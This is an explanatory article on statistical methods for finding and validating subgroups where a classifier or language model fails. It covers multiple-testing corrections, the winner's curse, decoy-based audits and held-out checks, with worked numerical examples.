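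Chance failures are much less likely in bigger groups. For 100 random pictures, the probability of the same drop in accuracy is less than one in a trillion. PRIME's minimality condition does little to rule out chance failures, because removing a tag from one brings accuracy back towards the average, just as it would for a real failure.

More often, the search finds a real failure but adds an irrelevant tag by chance. Suppose two tags mark a group with a true accuracy of 55%, and an unrelated third tag applies to 30 of its pictures. Accuracy on those 30 will be at least 5 points lower about 36% of the time, and a drop that size is enough for PRIME to treat the third tag as necessary. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) gives a medical example of such "superfluous" additions. If a group of genes causes a disease, a search will also link the disease to those genes plus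 an unrelated one, and doctors might then offer preventive care only to patients who have the extra gene.

Even when a failure is real, its severity is uncertain. If a classifier gets 40% of 30 pictures right, the 95% confidence interval is

40% ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30) ≈ 40% ± 18 points

The true accuracy could plausibly be 22% or 58%. Simple intervals like this are also less reliable for very small groups. In simulations of a different subgroup measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 cases and 95.6% with 200. The formula also assumes that someone chose the group before seeing the results.

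### Correcting for the number of tests

Testing eight harmless subgroups at the usual 5% threshold gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, as Chung and colleagues point out. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false finding across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold falls quickly as combinations get longer:

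| Attributes per candidate | Candidates from 40 attributes | Threshold for p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 0.00125 |
| Two | 780 | 0.000064 |
| Three | 9,880 | 0.0000051 |

In simulations, the Bonferroni correction controlled the family-wise error rate as intended. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) tested a correct model separately on several regions of its inputs. Without the correction, the error rate rose from 8.7% to 24.2% as the number of regions grew. With the correction, it stayed between 3.8% and 6.0%.

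The cost is that real failures also have to pass the stricter threshold. A developer who wants a list of leads to investigate may prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares each one with its rank times the chosen rate, divided by the number of tests. It then accepts the last p-value that passes and every smaller one. Here are five invented p-values with the thresholds that three methods would apply at 5%:

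| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm–Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts one finding, Holm–Bonferroni accepts two, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. The auditing toolbox *meval* (2025) uses Holm–Bonferroni, which controls the family-wise error rate, as Bonferroni does, but relaxes the threshold after each finding it accepts.

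Tests on overlapping subgroups are not independent, which complicates these methods. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. A variant without that requirement would be about seven times as strict for 780 pairs. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead resamples the data many times and records the largest chance deviation across all the subgroups each time. If many subgroups contain nearly the same people, their deviations rise and fall together, so this method's threshold is less strict than Bonferroni's.

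Another approach is to use looser thresholds for simpler findings. The tutorial describes dividing the permitted 5% equally among singles, pairs and triples, then equally among the candidates of each length. With 40 attributes, a single attribute would need a p-value below 0.0004 and a triple one below 0.0000017. Dividing the 5% equally among all 10,700 candidates would instead require a p-value below 0.0000047 for each, which is much stricter for single attributes but nearly three times looser for triples.

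Some combinations are so rare that no result could be significant, and a search can leave these out of the count. If a class has *N* pictures and the classifier gets *E* of them wrong, the smallest possible p-value for a combination found in λ pictures is the chance that all λ are errors:

smallest p-value = C(*E*, λ) ÷ C(*N*, λ)

C(*E*, λ) is the number of ways to choose λ pictures from *E*. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* uses this formula for combinations of genetic markers. With 140 errors in 1,000 pictures, a combination found in four pictures can't have a p-value below 0.00037, so it could never pass the threshold for 780 pairs, which is 5% divided by 780. If 400 of the pairs were that rare, the search could leave them out and divide 5% by 380 instead.

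Chung and colleagues can't know beforehand how many subgroups Slice Finder will test, so they use *alpha-investing*, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test draws on the budget, and each significant result adds to it. This is meant to keep the expected number of false findings below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all findings. They risk the whole budget on every test because they expect most of the real failures to be among the large subgroups, which are tested first. An early test without a significant result could therefore leave little budget for the narrower combinations tested later.

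The guarantee may also be weaker than it looks, because Slice Finder tests significance only on subgroups that already passed its effect-size threshold on the same data. According to the tutorial, such filtering can undermine error control unless the filter and the test are independent when there is no real effect. In Slice Finder, both depend on the same difference in loss, so they are closely related.

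### Why the worst group looks milder on new data

Selecting a subgroup for its low measured accuracy makes the model's failure on it look worse than it is. Suppose a subgroup has a true accuracy of 60%, which is 26 points below the class average of 86%. A search that tests 30 pictures from the subgroup and flags drops of at least 30 points will miss it about 71% of the time. When the search does flag it, chance has lowered the measured accuracy to 56% or less, with an average of about 49%. On new pictures, accuracy will be around 60%. The failure is real, but its apparent drop shrinks from 37 points to 26, much as PRIME's failures shrank on unseen pictures.

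Statisticians call this exaggeration the *winner's curse*. It also affects experiments that use the same data to pick the best-looking treatment and to measure its effect. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exaggeration grows with random noise and with the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. A search for very severe failures in very small groups is therefore especially prone to it.

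A large spread between groups can also be an illusion. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. The worst of 100 such groups will typically have a measured accuracy of about 65%, which would look like a 15-point failure. They prove that random error inflates the measured variance between groups:

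expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In this example, the true variance is zero, but the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Ordinary resampling doesn't fix this, because it adds a second source of noise. In 1,000 simulations, the usual 95% intervals never included the true variance, while intervals corrected for both sources of noise included it 99.7% of the time. With the uncorrected intervals, a real income classifier's true positive rate appeared to differ by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero difference for both.

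The simplest remedy is to search one part of the data and measure the selected groups on another. The second measurement is unbiased if nobody has used those examples to choose the groups. It also requires fewer tests. If a search picks five groups from four million, the second measurement has to correct for only five tests, so an overall significance level of 5% gives a threshold of 1% per group. The drawback is that each part has fewer examples, and a rare combination might appear almost entirely in one of them.

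A team can correct the estimate statistically without setting data aside. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes one way to do this for clinical trials, where a subgroup attracts attention because its treatment effect was extreme. The method requires selecting a group by the same statistic that is reported for it. A team that chose subgroups by SliceLine's score, for example, couldn't use the method directly to correct the subgroups' error rates.

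### Shuffled attributes as a yardstick

JANUS combines a comparison against chance with a check on held-out data. Repantis, Gawde and Singh apply it to a language model's mistakes in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026). The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no attributes and divides the test questions into two sets. In the first set, JANUS measures how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each attribute. It then makes *decoys* by shuffling an attribute's yes and no labels across the questions. A decoy has the same number of yes labels as the original, but any relationship it has with the mistakes is due to chance.

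At each possible threshold, JANUS estimates what share of the attributes above it could be there by chance:

estimated false share = (*L* ÷ *K*) × (decoys above the threshold) ÷ (real attributes above the threshold)

*L* is the number of real attributes and *K* the number of decoys. If six of 10 attributes and eight of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is (10 ÷ 200) × 8 ÷ 6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no more than 10%. It then confirms an attribute only if the held-out questions show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

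Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions with a deliberately planted difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions required one lookup from a project to its code, and others required a chain of three. An indirect question began with a staff badge, which added two lookups. The list had five basic attributes and five combinations, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten:

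| Attribute or combination | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference, first set | Difference, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
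| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve the long chain, and the researchers treat them as one pattern rather than five causes. The counts support this. On long-chain questions, the model got 29 of the 40 indirect ones and 23 of the 40 direct ones wrong. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21, so the data don't establish that indirect questions make long chains harder.

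Two of the other combinations have lower error rates than the long-chain questions they leave out. The error rate for long-chain questions was 62.5% with confusable names and 67.5% without them, and 57.5% with flattened tables and 72.5% without. JANUS confirms these combinations because it compares each one with all the remaining questions, two-thirds of which have short chains. To show that an added attribute matters, an auditor has to compare questions with and without it among those that share the other attributes. For this comparison, the tutorial recommends Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a random split would produce a difference at least as large.

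The list also left out the worst pair of attributes, which was a long chain and needed rows that were not near the end. SliceLine found an error rate of 88% for this pair. Together with the table, that implies an error rate of about 42% for long chains with the rows near the end. For short chains, the implied rates are about 12% when the rows are not near the end and 2% when they are. The interaction is about 35 percentage points, though it is much less clear in log-odds. JANUS confirmed both attributes separately but could not report the pair, because it only tests what is on its list.

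### No confirmed failures on two benchmarks

Repantis and colleagues also audited the same model on two public benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model correctly answered 84 of 150 MuSiQue questions and 56 of 115 LongBench v2 questions. JANUS tested attributes such as question length and number of distracting paragraphs, 7 on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none of them.

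SliceLine, by contrast, returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. Questions in the 93% group had short contexts, a high overlap in wording between question and context, and a low density of named entities. Whether that error rate is surprising depends on the group's size. The smallest group that can round to 93% has 14 questions, with 13 errors. About 1 in 1,500 random groups of 14 would have at least 13 errors, and 41 attributes form 10,660 triples, so a search could easily find a few such groups by chance. In a group of 40, the same error rate would be very hard to attribute to chance.

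JANUS used a benchmark with only single attributes, so it did not test the three-way group and did not refute this finding. A fair test would fix the combination first, then measure it on new questions.

A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows the danger of trusting the first measurement. Of 34 candidate attributes, 20 had an error-rate difference of at least 10 points in the first set, but only one exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys. Questions with a high density of named things had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. The p-value was 0.008 before correction and 0.28 after it, and the difference shrank to 5 points on the held-out questions.

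### False reports and missed failures

To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors so that any pattern had to be accidental, then repeated the audits 50,000 times. These are the shares of audits that confirmed at least one false pattern, with the same held-out check for both methods:

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS |
|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 1.4% | 3.3% |
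| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS does worst on LongBench v2 because it uses only 100 decoys for 41 attributes. If all 141 attributes and decoys were independent and unrelated to the errors, a real attribute would have the largest difference 29% of the time and would advance to the held-out check. The measured first-stage rate was 23%. With 1,000 decoys, the rate of confirmed false patterns fell from 8.4% to 3.7% in a matched comparison. On the actual audits, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six linked-table patterns as JANUS and none on the benchmarks, so the decoys had no demonstrated advantage over a standard method.

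The audits also had little *power*, the probability of detecting a real failure. In simulations the same size as the linked-table audit, when one attribute raised the error rate from 40% to 50%, JANUS confirmed the effect only 3.3% of the time. Reaching 80% power required a difference of about 36 or 37 points at that size, and about 46 or 47 points for LongBench v2. The benchmark audits could therefore have missed many failures that a developer would want to fix.

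The researchers give a formula for planning the held-out set:

*n* ≥ *z*² ÷ (δ − *c*)² × [(*p* + δ)(1 − *p* − δ) ÷ π + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − π)]

Here *p* is the error rate without the attribute, δ is the true difference, *c* is the smallest difference that counts, and π is the share of questions with the attribute. For an 80% chance of passing, *z* is 0.84. If the attribute raises the error rate from 40% to 60% and *c* is 10 points, testing an attribute that appears in half of the questions takes about 70 held-out questions. Testing a combination that appears in 2% of questions takes nearly 900. The first stage of the search needs separate data.

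An audit that finds nothing may mean that there is no disparity or that there was too little data to detect one. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients with known disparities. Across 15 attributes, the number of significant results correlated at 0.56 with the size of the disparity, and at 0.78 with its size relative to the smallest disparity the data could detect. Significance therefore depended partly on how much data each group had.

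Some groups are too small to give conclusive results. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a way to calculate how extreme the results for a group of a given size must be to count as evidence of a disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating groups below that limit as unresolved, and reporting their size, the raw disparity, its confidence interval and the smallest effect the data could detect. An auditor can then collect more data or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

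### Errors that new data will repeat

Testing findings on held-out data removes those that arose by chance, but errors in the method will recur on the new data. A tagger that confuses dark backgrounds with black apes will usually make the same mistake on new images. Automated judges can also repeat their errors. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that controls the false discovery rate when looking for changes in a model's behaviour, but its findings still depend on a noisy model-based judge and on the chosen prompts.

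A method can also guarantee a difference by the way it forms groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, clustered chest X-rays to find where a classifier for enlarged hearts performed poorly. Accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining X-rays in 11 of the 15 clusters, and in 8 of 17 groups based on recorded information such as age. The classifier was 61% accurate in the worst cluster, where it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but recognised only 2% of the normal ones.

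The clustering used the classifier's own predictions, and this cluster consists of X-rays that the classifier nearly always labelled as enlarged. Its accuracy on the cluster, 61%, is therefore close to the share of those patients who really had the condition. The result would probably recur on new X-rays, and it shows where false alarms are concentrated. But it gives little information about what those X-rays have in common besides the classifier's answer.

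### Checking one attribute and one combination

Suppose the city with the bicycle classifier has 40 attributes for its 10,000 photographs and wants to search every combination of up to three. It first divides the photographs into two halves, keeping pictures of the same scene together so that near-copies can't appear in both. It searches only the first half. The single attribute "night" seems worth pursuing, and so does the combination of night, rain and a rider in dark clothing, which has an error rate of 88%.

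Before looking at the second half, the team writes down the comparisons it will make and the smallest differences it would act on. Here are the invented held-out results:

| Held-out photographs | Dark clothing | Bright clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Night, rain | 40 errors in 50 (80%) | 20 in 50 (40%) |
| Night, dry | 54 in 450 (12%) | 36 in 450 (8%) |
| Day, rain | 12 in 200 (6%) | 8 in 200 (4%) |
| Day, dry | 70 in 1,800 (3.9%) | 60 in 1,800 (3.3%) |

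One comparison is enough to confirm that "night" is associated with errors. The error rate is 15% at night and 3.75% by day, a difference of about 11 points with a margin of error of 2. The team should also check whether rainy nights account for the whole difference. They don't, since the error rate is still 10% on dry nights, compared with 3.6% on dry days.

Checking whether all three attributes contribute to the failures takes three comparisons, each changing one attribute and keeping the other two. Without rain, the error rate falls from 80% to 12%, and by day it falls to 6%. The evidence is weakest for clothing. Bright clothing lowers the error rate to 40%, a difference of 40 points with a margin of error of about 18 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00008 for this difference, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for the four planned tests. If the team had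 tested all 10,700 candidates on the held-out half, the threshold would have been 0.0000047 and the clothing result would have failed.

The team should report the held-out error rate of 80%, not the 88% that drew its attention. It can also use the eight groups to test whether the three attributes interact. Dark clothing raises the error rate by 40 points on rainy nights, 4 on dry nights, about 2 on rainy days and 0.6 on dry days. The three-way interaction is therefore (40 − 4) − (2 − 0.6), or about 35 points, with a margin of error of about 19.

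The team could have concluded little from a clothing difference of 15 points, because 50 photographs with each kind of clothing give 80% power only for differences of about 33 points or more. To detect a 15-point difference with the same power, it would need roughly 240 rainy-night photographs with each kind of clothing. Until then, it should call the role of clothing unresolved.

The final step is to test whether dark clothing causes the failures, by recolouring the riders' clothes in rainy-night photographs. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, can then compare the classifier's predictions before and after the change. If the predictions barely change, the photographs of dark-clothed riders probably share some other difficulty, such as poorer street lighting, and adding more dark clothing to the training data may not help.
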